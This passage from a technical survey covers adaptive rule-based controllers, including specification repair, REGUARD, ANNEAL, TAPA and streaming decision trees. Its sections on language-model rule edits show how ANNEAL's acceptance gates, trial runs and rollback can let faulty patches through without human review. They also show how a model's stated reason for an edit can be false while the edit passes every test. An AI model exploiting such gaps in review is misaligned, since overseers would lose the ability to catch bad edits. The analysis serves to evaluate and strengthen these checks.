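Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues give a proof sketch that their repairs are sound. Part of the result is that anything the old assumptions allowed, the new ones allow too, and the same holds for the guarantees. Over a series of repairs, the guarantees form a chain:

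$$\mathcal{G}_0 \rightarrow \mathcal{G}_1 \rightarrow \mathcal{G}_2 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow \mathcal{G}_n$$

Any behaviour that satisfies one version of a guarantee also satisfies every later version, because the procedure can keep or weaken a guarantee but has no step to strengthen it again.

Benjamin worried that if a program rewrites an assumption to fit a passing anomaly, normal behaviour may violate the new version when it resumes, and the specification could flip back and forth. He therefore recommended revising an assumption only after repeated violations. Repairs that only weaken an assumption avoid this problem because they still allow the normal behaviour, but a single faulty sensor reading can change the specification permanently.

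How much this matters depends on the form of the repair. If methane and high water never coincide again, the phrase "and no methane" doesn't change what the pump must do. But if the submarine's oxygen supply returns to normal, the two deepest rescue goals stay missing until somebody restores them.

Repeated small repairs can also narrow a rule until it applies in very few situations. With ten yes-or-no inputs there are 1,024 situations, and a rule with one condition applies in 512 of them. If each repair adds a condition on another input, the rule applies in 256 situations after the first repair and in one after the ninth. By then it has ten conditions, and a reader would struggle to see its original purpose.

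The pump's rules could soon need a second repair. If a long methane spell fills the sump to 18 units and the heaviest inflow continues, one step of pumping lowers the water to 14 units and a second lowers it to 10, the threshold for high water. Assumption 1, that two steps of pumping clear high water, would then fail. The two original guarantees don't rely on this assumption, but the goal of eventually clearing the water does. A program that could only delete formulas would have to drop that goal, but it could be kept by a program able to weaken the assumption to "after two steps of pumping, the water *eventually* drops".

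Researchers disagree about how far to weaken an assumption. Benjamin looks for the weakest assumptions that leave the specification realisable, because the controller then has to do its job in as many situations as possible. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel prefer the strongest assumptions that fit what has been observed, for reasons related to later repairs.

Suppose that methane and high water first coincide at night during heavy inflow. A cautious program would now assume that they coincide only at night *and* during heavy inflow, while a bolder one might allow for it on any night. If they then coincide by day, again during heavy inflow, the cautious program can change its assumption to "only during heavy inflow", which covers both cases. The bolder program must allow for heavy inflow as well as every night. Each extra possibility allows the environment another move, so the bolder program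 is more likely to lose a guarantee. The cautious program needs more frequent repairs, each of which somebody has to review.

### Repairing the rules or learning them again

Instead of patching the rules after each violation, a program can collect many failures and learn rules from all of them together. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, take this approach with neural controllers for computer networks. Their system, REGUARD, searches for failures in advance. It looks for network conditions $e$ in which a controller $\pi$ has high *regret*:

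$$R(e) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi'; e) - J(\pi; e)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward. Ideally $\Pi$ would include the best possible controller, but in practice REGUARD compares $\pi$ with established hand-written methods. Regret is low when conditions are so bad that nothing works, so the search concentrates on avoidable failures. In one case, a link had plenty of capacity but occasionally lost data. Sage, a neural network that decides how fast to send data, slowed down so much that it delivered 94 per cent less data than a standard method.

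REGUARD then compares the two step by step, finds the states in which the neural controller was too aggressive or too cautious, and turns them into rules with thresholds. A rule makes a limited correction only when its condition matches; otherwise the controller's action stands. A few rules can cover many failures because the worst failures tend to come from the same mistakes. For example, a load balancer called Park kept sending small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle.

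Hè and colleagues tested REGUARD on three controllers and found conditions in which each lost 43 to 64 per cent of the achievable performance. The first round of rules reduced these gaps by 79 to 85 per cent. The rules also helped in difficult conditions that other search methods had found and REGUARD had not learned from.

An adaptive controller could go further and relearn its whole rule set whenever new evidence arrives. A learner that had both coincidences in the mine from the start could infer "only during heavy inflow" directly, regardless of which came first. If engineers discover that the methane sensor was faulty at 03:10, they can delete that reading and relearn the rules without it. With a chain of local repairs, they would have to go back to an earlier version and repeat every later repair.

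Local repair ensures consistency better than learning rules from examples does. The synthesis tool proves that a controller can meet all the repaired guarantees together, and the new guarantees allow everything the old ones did. Rules learned from examples need a separate check for consistency. REGUARD's main theorem bounds the gap between the worst failure its search finds and the true worst case, but it does not cover the rules.

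Local repair is also easier on people who already know the rules. An operator who knew the pump's guarantees has only one new phrase to learn. An algorithm that relearns the rules can change their wording even where behaviour stays the same. For example, it could replace the priority list "methane: off; high water: on; otherwise: off" with "high water and no methane: on; otherwise: off", which gives the same action for all four combinations of methane and water level. But the new list has no separate methane rule, so an operator who wants to know why methane stopped the pump will find only "otherwise".

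A solver can confirm that two such lists behave identically, so reviewers need not recheck the behaviour, although operators still have to learn the new text. A learner could also look for the smallest edit to the current rules that fits all the evidence. This would preserve most of the familiar wording, but the result would again depend partly on the order in which earlier violations occurred.

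## Rule changes written by language models and the tests they must pass

A language model can draw on knowledge from ordinary text, such as the fact that methane explodes, which is unavailable to a repair program such as ILASP. It can also work from an error message that nobody has translated into logic. But its edits come without the proof that a synthesis tool provides, so systems that let a model rewrite rules test the proposed changes before applying them to the running controller.

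### From a failed booking to a new rule

*ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans tasks such as travel bookings and online orders. Each of its operators pairs an action with its preconditions.

1. **Detect the failure.** A user asks for a hotel from 10 to 12 April. The booking service refuses the payment, because company policy blocks corporate cards from 10 to 15 April.
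2. **Locate the rule.** The system scores all 12 operators for their likely responsibility. Hotel booking comes first, with 0.92.
3. **Propose an edit.** A language model receives a short, structured description of the failure and must answer in a fixed format. It adds a precondition that the card isn't blocked on the dates of the stay.
4. **Test it.** The system checks the edit for contradictions, replays past failures with it, and makes five trial runs, all successful.
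5. **Install it.** The planner tries again, finds that the corporate card fails the new precondition, and uses a personal one.
6. **Keep a rollback.** The system stores the steps that would restore the old operator.

The whole process took 1 minute 47 seconds.

The testing step is older than language models. Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, describes agents whose plans change through small evolutionary alterations while they run. A verifier checks the initial plan and rechecks it after every change, and the agent repairs any plan that violates a constraint. Gordon mainly wanted to make rechecking fast enough for agents that must respond quickly.

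Designers disagree about how much a model should be allowed to change. TAPA, the system in *Tapas are free!* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025, AAAI-26), lets the model replace the small programs behind a controller's named intentions. In ANNEAL, the model patches individual operators. *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) is a useful comparison because it uses a predefined mapping from failures to edits instead of a model's proposals.

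| | TAPA | ANNEAL | Garrone's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may change | The programs that carry out each intention | An operator's preconditions, effects and tool formats | The rule list, by adding, deleting or reprioritising a rule |
| Who proposes | Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | A predefined mapping from failures to edits |
| What can stop an edit | A parallel simulation | A score, two vetoes, a person, and trial runs | Thresholds and guardrails in held-out simulations |

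### Swapping programs under a fixed name

For TAPA's network-defence test, the designers defined four intentions: observe, defend, validate and alert. A neural network picks an intention based on the state of the computer network, and a small program carries it out. The program for "defend", for example, might limit the rate of traffic or block listed addresses. If the server is up less than half the time, or the number of traffic flows exceeds three times the normal level, a language model combines stored programs or writes new ones. Each candidate must perform well enough in a parallel simulation before it replaces the current program. In one worked example, uptime had fallen to 22 per cent, and a combination of rate limiting and blacklisting passed the test by raising it to 72 per cent in simulation.

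Hu and colleagues simulated attacks in which hijacked computers, or bots, flood a server with traffic. They set up the baselines in one environment and then tested them in four others with different attacks or larger networks. Uptime in this table covers all the environments, while the other columns cover only the largest, which had 40 bots and 80 legitimate clients.

| Controller | Uptime | Bots found | Legitimate clients flagged |
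|---|---|---|---|
| TAPA | 77.7% | 40 | 10 |
| Neural policy, fixed programs | 70.5% | 39 | 45 |
| Simpler learned policy, fixed programs | 55.7% | 37 | 70 |
| Static rules | 48.1% | 6 | 12 |
| GPT-4o choosing every action | 27.6% | 18 | 37 |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because that baseline uses the same type of neural network as TAPA to choose among intentions. Swapping programs seems to have added about 7 points of uptime and prevented most of the false alarms. The last row supports TAPA's division of labour, because a language model did badly when it had to make each decision itself.

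These numbers come from very little simulated time, though. Each simulation lasted five seconds, so if the overall uptime is an average of the five environments, TAPA's lead over the neural baseline is about 1.8 seconds out of 25. Every detection and false-alarm rate in the paper corresponds to a whole number of machines, which suggests one run per environment. TAPA decides whether to adapt by looking at a 20-second window, and Hu and colleagues don't explain how that works in a five-second simulation. They also don't say whether the simulated clock kept running while the model wrote its program, or whether the test environments were among the several they simulated to build TAPA's store of programs.

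The parallel simulation can detect only the problems it measures. A program that blacklists nearly everybody would turn customers away, but it would pass a test of uptime alone because the server would stay responsive.

TAPA's programs are readable, but the reason for choosing an intention is in a neural network's weights, as with the shielded pump's decision to start early. Swapping programs also changes what the intention means, much as the meaning of "warm" changed in the fuzzy controller. The network learned when to defend while "defend" referred to one program. If that program limited traffic and its replacement blocks addresses, a needless defence does more harm, but the network still chooses to defend in the same situations. Hu and colleagues present avoiding retraining, which they say typically takes hours, as a main advantage, so this mismatch is part of the design.

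They used a different task to test the value of keeping records. Ten simulated aircraft had to hold a circular formation in a storm, and they scored the formation from 0 to 100 after each of three rounds of adaptation.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.3 | 81.7 | 86.2 |
| Without stored adaptation records | 65.1 | 68.9 | 62.4 |
| Without expert knowledge | 38.6 | 54.2 | 62.7 |
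| Without either | 4.2 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

The records hold earlier conditions, programs and outcomes, and the model retrieves them when it writes the next program. The log that an auditor would want also improves performance here, by almost 24 points in the last round. The result comes from one task and three rounds, with no measure of variation. The fall from 68.9 to 62.4 is also surprising, because the system simulates every candidate first. The storm may have differed between rounds, or the simulation may have required only an acceptable score, so a worse program could replace a better one.

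### ANNEAL's acceptance formula

ANNEAL's model can add a precondition, refine an operator's stated effect, or update the format of a call to an outside tool. A parser discards anything else. A patch $\Delta$ then needs a sufficient score, and neither of two guardrails may veto it:

$$\text{accept}(\Delta) \iff S(\Delta) \ge 0.18 \ \wedge\ \text{no veto}$$

$$S = 0.40\,P + 0.25\,C + 0.25\,U - 0.10\,R - \lambda$$

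Plausibility $P$ measures the probability the language model assigns to the patch relative to a minimal edit. Consistency $C$ is 1 if the patched operator fits the current state and the domain's fixed constraints, and 0 otherwise. Utility $U$ is the share of 20 similar past failures that the patch would have prevented, with failures it would only have softened counted as half. Risk $R$ combines the chance of breaking a value rule with the share of rules affected, and $\lambda$ penalises evaluations that run over budget.

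The value guardrail vetoes any patch that would enable a prohibited action or weaken the conditions of an obligatory one. The causal guardrail estimates how far a patch's effects would spread, and vetoes the patch if they reach too far or can't be identified well enough. A patch also goes to a person if its risk is above 0.6 or its score is below 0.5. The rest get up to eight trial runs in a sandbox and need a pass rate of 80 per cent.

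A threshold of 0.18 is very low. A patch can pass even if it contradicts the domain's constraints, would have prevented no past failure, and has the same likelihood under the model as the minimal edit. Such a patch has a plausibility of 0.5 and scores 0.20 before the risk penalty. The limit of 0.5 is a stronger safeguard because it sends this patch to a person. However, a consistent but useless patch with a plausibility of 0.7 and a risk of 0.1 scores 0.52 and proceeds without human review.

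Plausibility has the largest weight and comes from a language model's probabilities. Hakim and colleagues report that it agreed well with human judgements of 200 patches (a rank correlation of 0.83). It therefore predicts well which edits look right to people, but people can also find a wrong edit plausible.

Two of the paper's published scores do not match the formula, so they are of little use to an auditor as a record. For the hotel patch, the printed components are 0.97, 1.0, 0.8 and a risk of 0.122. The formula gives 0.826, but the paper prints 0.838, which is the result without the risk penalty. In a second example, the paper prints 0.87 where the formula gives 0.788. Both patches would pass with either score.

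The trial runs catch large faults more reliably than small ones. A patch can fail one of eight runs and still pass. If it breaks one task in five, it will pass about half the time, and if it breaks one in ten, about 81 per cent of the time. These figures ignore the half credit that ANNEAL gives for partial successes.

Rollback is slower still. After installation, each patch has a trust score

$$\rho = \frac{s + 2}{s + f + 3}$$

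where $s$ and $f$ count its successes and failures. The system flags a patch for rollback if $\rho$ is below 0.3 over ten tasks. With two successes and eight failures, $\rho$ is 0.31 and the patch stays. A person's approval counts as five successes, so an approved patch could fail all ten tasks and still have a score of 0.39.

### Fourteen patches and no refusals

The main comparison ran three systems on three sets of 25 tasks, with three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 27 runs. Only nine of the runs used ANNEAL. The others used ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions and keeps no memory between tasks, or Reflexion, which writes itself notes about its failures.

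All three systems completed nearly all the travel tasks. In e-commerce, Reflexion completed 74 of 75 tasks, ANNEAL 71 and ReAct 59. ANNEAL installed two or three patches per e-commerce run. Reflexion and ReAct made no lasting repairs because neither can edit an operator.

The value of a lasting repair is clearer in a separate stress test, in which Hakim and colleagues changed the format that an ordering tool expects, so that every order placed in the old format failed. ANNEAL patched the operator at the first failure and never hit the fault again on six later tasks. Reflexion still hit the fault on 72 per cent of those later tasks, though it found ways round it and completed 94 per cent of them. When the later requests used different wording, ANNEAL hit the fault in none of 18 tasks, Reflexion in 7 and ReAct in 11. A similar operator whose fields have other names still needs its own patch.

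The experiments are much less informative about the gates. By the reported averages, ANNEAL's nine runs produced 14 patches, and the gates accepted all of them. The system rolled none back. When Hakim and colleagues switched off both guardrails but kept the trial runs, the same share of tasks succeeded with the same number of patches. They explain that these were low-risk local repairs that deserved to pass. That may well be true, and it has some direct support. In three sets of 30 tasks that the patches should not have affected, every task still succeeded afterwards. But a gate that accepts everything would have produced the same results, so these runs can't show whether ANNEAL's gates would stop a bad patch.

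Hakim and colleagues recognised this bias and added a test with six sensitive edits. In six order-placement tasks, the shop's login format changed, and each time the model proposed replacing the old credential with a new one. The causal guardrail rated every proposal as having a high impact on authentication and referred it to a person. Nobody answered during the test, and the system completed none of the tasks. With all the safeguards off, it installed the edit on the first task and completed all six.

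The guardrail responds to edits that touch authentication. But the test used only one edit, proposed six times, and that edit appeared to be good in simulation. The test therefore measures the downside of caution, not whether the review catches harmful edits. Testing that would have required a harmful credential change that looks routine.

The gates vetoed patches outright only in a set of eight artificial ones, where every decision matched the expected one. The paper gives two different breakdowns of these decisions. In one, the gates installed three patches, referred three to a person and vetoed two. In the other, they passed four safe patches, referred two and vetoed two. With only eight cases, a perfect result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 30 per cent.

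### A check that first drafts often fail

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* uses a stricter test, and there is good evidence that the test rejects rule lists. In one task, a robot whose moves sometimes slip sideways must visit three goals in order on a grid. It must reach each goal with a probability of at least 0.8 and avoid a moving obstacle on each leg with a probability of at least 0.7. A program called PRISM uses a model of the map to compute the worst-case probabilities under a rule list, and the list passes only if it meets every requirement.

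This format is restrictive too, allowing no numbers in conditions except 0 and 1, so the language model can't memorise particular squares. If a rule list fails, the model receives a report of where and why. One early list had a probability of only 0.187 of avoiding the obstacle on the first leg. The report identified the rule responsible and a move it allowed that could slip into the obstacle's path. In its next draft, the model added "not risky" to that rule.

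On average, first drafts passed on at most half of the maps or games they were written for, although the models were from 2026 and much newer than ANNEAL's. On randomly drawn maps, feedback and automatic repair raised the share from 50 to 92 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when the model started again each time. The gate continued to reject lists during operation. When no stored list was suitable, the system produced an acceptable new one in 12 of 17 attempts on the grids and in none of 13 in Pac-Man. On the grids, a solution existed every time the system gave up, so the generator was responsible for those failures.

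Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 808 seconds to generate a new one, so skipping the check would save little time. However, PRISM needs a model of the environment with probabilities for every move. Such a model can be built from a map, but not for a shop whose suppliers change their software without notice, which is why ANNEAL relies on replays and trial runs. PRISM's guarantee also applies only to the modelled map and doesn't extend to a real building where the floor is more slippery.

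### Choosing from a fixed set of edits

Garrone limits the proposals to edits predefined for each kind of diagnosed failure. The protocol then tests the edited controller with random seeds, or copies of starting states, set aside beforehand. An edit that suits only the run in which the failure occurred should do badly in these tests.

The benchmark simulates a business that orders stock with limited money. Some failures came from a lack of resources, and no single edit repaired them. For example, changing the sequence of a firm's ordering rules doesn't give it the money to buy the stock it needs. Other edits partly repaired a failure but violated a threshold or a guardrail, so the protocol rejected them. In another case, Garrone had removed a rule that smooths orders, which made them fluctuate too much, and a single edit repaired the fault.

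The successful case was easy because Garrone created the fault by deleting a rule, and adding rules is one of the permitted edits. It confirms that the sequence works from diagnosis to retest, but not that it could fix a fault whose remedy nobody had listed. The two kinds of failure are more valuable because they show the protocol rejecting an edit, and ANNEAL's ordinary runs include no such case.

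A small set of edits also makes a negative result easier to interpret. When a language model finds no repair, engineers don't know whether one exists, but a program can simulate every edit in a small set. Suppose an edit can move or delete one of the pump's three rules, or add one of five rules from a catalogue in any of four positions. That gives 4 new orders, 3 deletions and 20 additions, or 27 edits. If none of them works, engineers know that they need more than one edit or a new kind of rule.

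### Whether the model's reason is the real one

Both TAPA and ANNEAL store a reason with each edit. In ANNEAL's record for the card patch, the reason is that the new precondition lets the planner avoid a payment that policy forbids. In TAPA's sample record, the reason is "higher traffic rate detected". These reasons resemble the justifications that MYCIN's rules lacked, but they can be false even when the edits pass every test.

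Suppose the language model had written a cruder rule, "don't use the corporate card from 10 to 15 April", and explained that policy blocks the card on those dates, when the card had really reached its monthly limit. Every trial run would succeed, because a personal card works whichever explanation is true. On 16 April, a reviewer who trusted the model's explanation would delete the rule as out of date, and bookings would fail again until the end of the month.

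The tests can't detect this, because they don't use the explanation. ANNEAL's formula has no term for it, so replacing the explanation would not change the decision. A language model produces the edit and the explanation as two pieces of text, and nothing in either system links them. In Swartout's XPLAIN, by contrast, the recorded fact produced the check.

A false reason can also affect later edits, because TAPA retrieves its old records, including the stored reasons, when it writes new programs. The ablation doesn't show whether the reasons help, because Hu and colleagues removed the whole record. They could test this by deleting only the reasons and keeping the conditions, programs and outcomes.

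*Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test an explanation separately from the rule change. The system plays Atari-style games using readable rules and a "mechanism memory" that predicts what each action will do. A language model proposes changes to both. To test the memory, the system returns to a saved moment in the game, tries a short sequence of actions, and compares the result with the prediction. Some sequences differ from what the player did, so an explanation that only fits past events is likely to fail.

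Their rule for accepting an edit compares four measures $V$ before and after it: the game score, the accuracy of answers to questions about the game, and the accuracy of predictions about recorded events and about these new trials. By default, the system accepts an edit if

$$\exists j:\ \Delta V_j \ge \tau_j \quad \text{and} \quad \forall k:\ \Delta V_k \ge -\rho_k$$

To be accepted, an edit must improve at least one measure by a set amount $\tau_j$ and lower none by more than a tolerance $\rho_k$. An edit that improves the explanation can therefore be accepted without raising the score. However, losses can accumulate because the system compares each edit with the latest accepted version. If the tolerance is one point, ten edits in a row could each lower the same measure by a point. Also comparing each edit with a fixed earlier version would prevent this.

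The same kind of test would expose the mistake about the card. The test is to try a payment on 12 April with a corporate card that still has money on it. If policy blocks the dates, the payment will fail, and if the limit was the problem, it will succeed. One trial in a sandbox that reproduces the bank's rules would show which of the two explanations is right, but another hundred successful bookings with personal cards would not.

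A successful prediction supports the claim that the reason is true. Whether the reason led the model to write the edit is a separate question, which matters to anyone studying the model. Someone reviewing the controller usually doesn't need to answer it, since a true reason justifies the rule whatever process produced it. Until someone has run such a trial, it is safest to record the model's explanation as an assumption, marked as written by the model and untested. Truth maintenance could then flag the card rule as soon as a corporate card works on a date when the explanation implies it shouldn't.

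## Whether rules stay readable as conditions change: measurements and reader studies

ANNEAL and TAPA test edits before installing them, but passing these tests doesn't show that a person can still follow the rules after many edits. Finding out whether they can would require changing a controller's surroundings, letting it adapt, and measuring its performance and readability together. Most existing studies either track accuracy and size as data change or ask people to rate a finished set of rules, but not both.

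### What a fair test would compare

Researchers should test four controllers under the same changes: a fixed rule list, an adaptive rule list, a fixed neural network, and a neural network that keeps learning. If they compared only the adaptive rule list with the fixed network, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the adaptation or the rules. It is also useful to test a fixed rule list written with advance knowledge of the change, like the prebuilt shield in the submarine test, to measure how much performance the adaptive list loses by starting without that knowledge.

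The kind of change matters too. Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026), in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, distinguish four patterns, all of which could occur in the mine:

- **Abrupt:** a new seam opens and the inflow of water doubles overnight.
- **Gradual:** crews move to a new coal face over several weeks, so shifts with the old conditions become rarer.
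- **Incremental:** the pump wears out and removes slightly less water each month.
- **Recurring:** every winter is wet.

A controller that does well under one pattern of change may do badly under another. In Kelly and colleagues' pole-balancing test, evolved programs clearly beat a recurrent network under sudden changes but not under gradual ones. Recurring changes also test whether earlier rules return in the same wording, for example when winter comes round again, which matters to operators. The test also needs at least one change that the rules' existing terms can't describe, such as a second dangerous gas, or it will cover only what the designers planned for.

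Assis and colleagues also distinguish a change in how often each input occurs from a change in the right answer for a given input. If it only rains more, the pump's rules are as correct as before. Editing them anyway gives readers more to learn with no benefit, so a fair test should include some changes that require no edit.

Performance over time, the number of rules and their length are easy to record. Turnover, meaning how much of the rule set changes, is harder to measure because the result depends on what one counts. Three possible edits to the pump's three-line list show how much the counts can differ.

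| Edit | Lines changed | Situations that a different line now decides | Situations with a different action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put "high tariff: off" at the top | 1 added | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Relearn the list as "high water and no methane: on; otherwise: off" | 2 removed, 1 added | 3 of 4 | None |
| Lower the "high water" mark from 10 units to 8 | None | Clean air and 8 to 10 units of water | Clean air and 8 to 10 units of water |

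The relearned list is the most disruptive edit when measured by changed lines, even though the pump behaves the same as before. The new water mark does not show up in that count. A test should therefore report all three counts.

### Trees that grow with the data

Most of the evidence on rules that change with incoming data comes from programs that predict rather than control. Many of these programs use decision trees. A tree that predicts methane might first test whether the air pressure is below some value and then whether a machine is cutting coal. Each path from the top of the tree to a final answer, or leaf, is a readable rule.

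Domingos and Hulten introduced the Hoeffding tree in 2000 to grow such trees from data that arrive one reading at a time. It starts as a single leaf. At regular intervals, the algorithm compares the two inputs that would best divide the readings at each leaf, and splits the leaf on the better one if its lead is at least

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of readings at the leaf, $R$ is the range of the quality measure, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. If $R$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.001, a lead of 0.1 is enough after about 350 readings, but a lead of 0.01 takes about 35,000. To avoid such long waits, the algorithm splits anyway once $\epsilon$ falls below a threshold chosen by the user. A reader can't see which splits came about this way. If air pressure barely beat temperature, slightly different data would have produced a rule about temperature.

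A basic Hoeffding tree only grows, so old rules become longer but never disappear. A later version, the Extremely Fast Decision Tree, rechecks its splits every 2,000 readings by default and replaces a branch when another split has become clearly better. This lets it correct an early mistake, but the number of rules readers must relearn depends on where the mistake was. If the top split of a tree with 16 leaves changes, all 16 rules change.

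The formula's guarantee is also weaker than it seems. In *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference*, Amoukou, Mishra and Veloso (2026) point out that it holds for a number of readings fixed in advance, whereas the algorithm checks repeatedly and stops the first time the lead is large enough. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 64 per cent. Checks on accumulating data aren't independent, so the chance grows more slowly, but it can still approach certainty. The resulting tree may therefore contain rules that reflect only noise.

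Their replacement tests each proposed split in shadow mode. The undivided leaf and the divided one both predict every reading before the answer arrives, and $\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the split reduced the error. A notional gambler starts with a wealth $W$ of 1 and bets a fraction $\beta_t$ of it on the split each time:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}(1 + \beta_t \Delta_t)$$

If the split never has an advantage, the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, no matter how often anyone checks. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the gambler must reach 1,000. A gambler who always bets half the wealth on a split that reduces the error by 0.1 every time would need 142 readings. The method gives each candidate split a small share of a total error budget, which limits the chance of even one false split over the life of the tree. Amoukou and colleagues report that their trees were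 consistently smaller and predicted better on changing data.

This is good for readers, but the test shows only that a split helped at some point, not that it still helps. The published algorithm adds splits and has no step for removing them, so a rule that was useful during a wet March can remain in the tree all summer.

The most accurate stream learners are harder to read because they combine many trees. In an Adaptive Random Forest, as Assis and colleagues describe it, every tree has one detector that warns of a possible change and another that confirms it. A warning starts a new tree in the background, which replaces the old one if the change is confirmed. The trees vote on each prediction, and the more accurate ones get more weight. If each leaf counts as one rule, a forest of 100 trees with 20 leaves each has 2,000 rules. Each prediction depends on 100 of them, one from each tree, and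 replacing a single tree can change 20.

By contrast, *Tree of Concepts* (2026), which concerns predictions from changing clinical data, trains a shallow tree on early data and then freezes it. Each leaf becomes a named category with a fixed definition, while the model that uses the categories continues to learn. This prevents the drift seen in the fuzzy controller, whose "warm" moved from 22 to 25 degrees. However, if a boundary that matters later falls inside a frozen leaf, the categories cannot represent it.

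### Why accurate prediction is not enough for control

Results for predictors don't carry over directly to controllers. A stream learner usually receives the correct answer after each prediction, and a wrong prediction doesn't change the next reading. But if a controller balancing a pole on a cart pushes the cart the wrong way, the pole will already be falling before its next push.

In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) converted trained neural controllers into ordered rule lists in Prolog, a logic programming language. On CartPole, the standard pole-balancing task, a list of nine rules agreed with the network in about 90 per cent of the states set aside for testing. But when the list controlled the cart, it scored about 210, compared with the network's 490, and almost never succeeded.

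The method divides each sensor's range into $B$ bands and builds rules from the boundaries between them. It then runs the task with the rule list, computes the action the network would have taken in each state the list reached, and learns a new list from those actions. Finer bands allow a closer match to the network but need more rules.

| Task | Rules and score with 2 bands | Rules and score with 12 bands | Network's score |
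|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole | 9 rules, about 210 | About 120 rules, 480 | 490 |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-link arm | About 12 rules, −87.2 | About 85 rules, −84.7 | −84.3 |
| LunarLander: land a spacecraft | About 20 rules, −201 | About 300 rules, 155 | 221 |

On Acrobot, about 73 extra rules raised the score by only 2.5 points, so most readers would be better off with the short list. On LunarLander, the lander crashes when controlled by the short list, and even 300 rules don't perform as well as the network.

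These figures measure how much longer a rule list gets when it describes a fixed controller more precisely. Garrido-Merchán froze each network before converting it, and the 12-rule and 85-rule lists are alternative descriptions of the same kind of controller, not one controller before and after a change, so they don't show that adaptive rule lists grow over time. The figures do suggest that if a change calls for finer distinctions, the list must become longer, less accurate, or richer in vocabulary. In the worst case, a diagonal boundary across $d$ inputs crosses on the order of $B^{d-1}$ grid cells, where $B$ is the number of bands per input, so doubling the bands for Acrobot's six inputs could mean 32 times as many cells. The actual lists grew much more slowly, with about seven times as many rules for six times as many bands.

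The number of rules also gives a flattering picture of the short list. Garrido-Merchán prints one with 11 rules and considers it easy for a person to audit "at a glance". Its eighth rule has a single condition: if the sine of the first link's angle is at least −0.027, apply no torque. But the seven rules above it claim most of those states. Subtracting them leaves an effective condition with six parts, one for every input:

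$$\begin{aligned} &\sin\theta_1 \ge -0.027,\quad \cos\theta_1 < 0.746,\quad \sin\theta_2 < 0.089,\\ &\cos\theta_2 < 0.416,\quad \omega_1 < -0.022,\quad \omega_2 < 0.148 \end{aligned}$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two angles, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are their speeds. Someone who read only the eighth rule would expect the motor to rest far more often than it does. The eleventh rule never applies, because the tenth has no conditions. So a study that tracks rule length over time should measure each rule's effective conditions.

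Rules can sometimes handle new conditions without being edited. In another of Garrido-Merchán's tests, a simulated agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The rules, derived on an 8-by-8 grid, used phrases such as "facing the door" and "on the way to the key". The rule lists had a median of nine rules and, unchanged, scored 0.947 on a 6-by-6 grid and 0.988 on a 16-by-16 grid. Decision trees that used the same kind of phrases transferred equally well. Trees that used row and column numbers had more than 350 leaves and scored zero on both new grids.

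With the right vocabulary, the rules didn't need to adapt to a new size, but somebody had to supply that vocabulary. "On the way to the key" stands for a shortest-path search, which the nine rules don't include. In a similar task, a list of eight rules was part of a 133-line program. Single edits also had large effects in that task. Adding one rule raised the scores of two faulty lists from 0.50 to 0.81, the best possible score.

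Designers can limit the number of rules directly. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves ordered rule lists with a maximum length that the user sets. It presents evolution through direct interaction as a way to adapt in real time, but its benchmarks are the standard versions of CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar, in which the physics stays the same. If the physics changed, the cap would keep the rule count from growing, so any difficulty in adapting would have to show up as a lower score or higher rule turnover.

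### Explanations that stay the same while the actions change

*ANSR-DT* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital twin, a software model that runs alongside industrial equipment, that appears to provide stable explanations as it adapts. A neural network detects unusual sensor patterns, a program turns its findings into Prolog rules, and a second neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the corrections. The system had the same 14 rules after 200,704 steps of training the second network as it had after 10,240, although the corrections had become bolder.

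Hakim and colleagues conclude that the rules capture fundamental relationships in the process and keep explanations consistent as the policy evolves. The design allows a simpler explanation. The program extracts its rules from the detector, and the extra training changed only the network that chooses corrections. With the same detector and the same data, the same rules should come out, whether or not they describe the process well. (The paper also states that results from reinforcement learning update the rules, but its algorithm contains no step that does so.)

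In one worked example, pressure had fallen to 18 kilopascals and efficiency was low. A rule fired and produced the labels "System Stress" and "Critical State", and the second network then raised the pressure and lowered the temperature and vibration. The rule explains the alarm but not those corrections or their size, and a network that made larger corrections would have produced the same log. Even the explanation of the alarm is incomplete, because the printed rule also requires low temperature and low vibration, which the example doesn't mention.

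To separate stability from indifference, an experimenter could give both versions of the second network the same sensor readings and find the cases in which they act differently. If the explanations are the same in those cases, they can't be what distinguishes the actions. Readers would supply a numerical version of the test. Suppose the two versions differ in a share $D$ of cases, and readers use the explanation to predict whether the controller will raise or lower the pressure. Since the readers see the same explanation both times, they have no basis for changing their prediction, and it can be right for at most one version wherever the two disagree. Their average accuracy therefore can't exceed

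$$1 - \frac{D}{2}$$

or 85 per cent if the versions differ in 30 per cent of cases. A more drastic check would reverse the network's pressure corrections on purpose. Any explanation of the controller's actions should then change.

The experiment also needs a case in which the rules should change. If engineers refitted the plant so that low pressure became normal, and retrained the detector, the rule about low pressure should disappear. If it remained, its stability would be a fault, because the rule would no longer describe how the detector works. If the rules changed in this case and stayed the same when only the corrections changed, they would be good explanations of the alarms, but an operator would still need a separate explanation for the corrections.

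### What ten practitioners thought of learned rules

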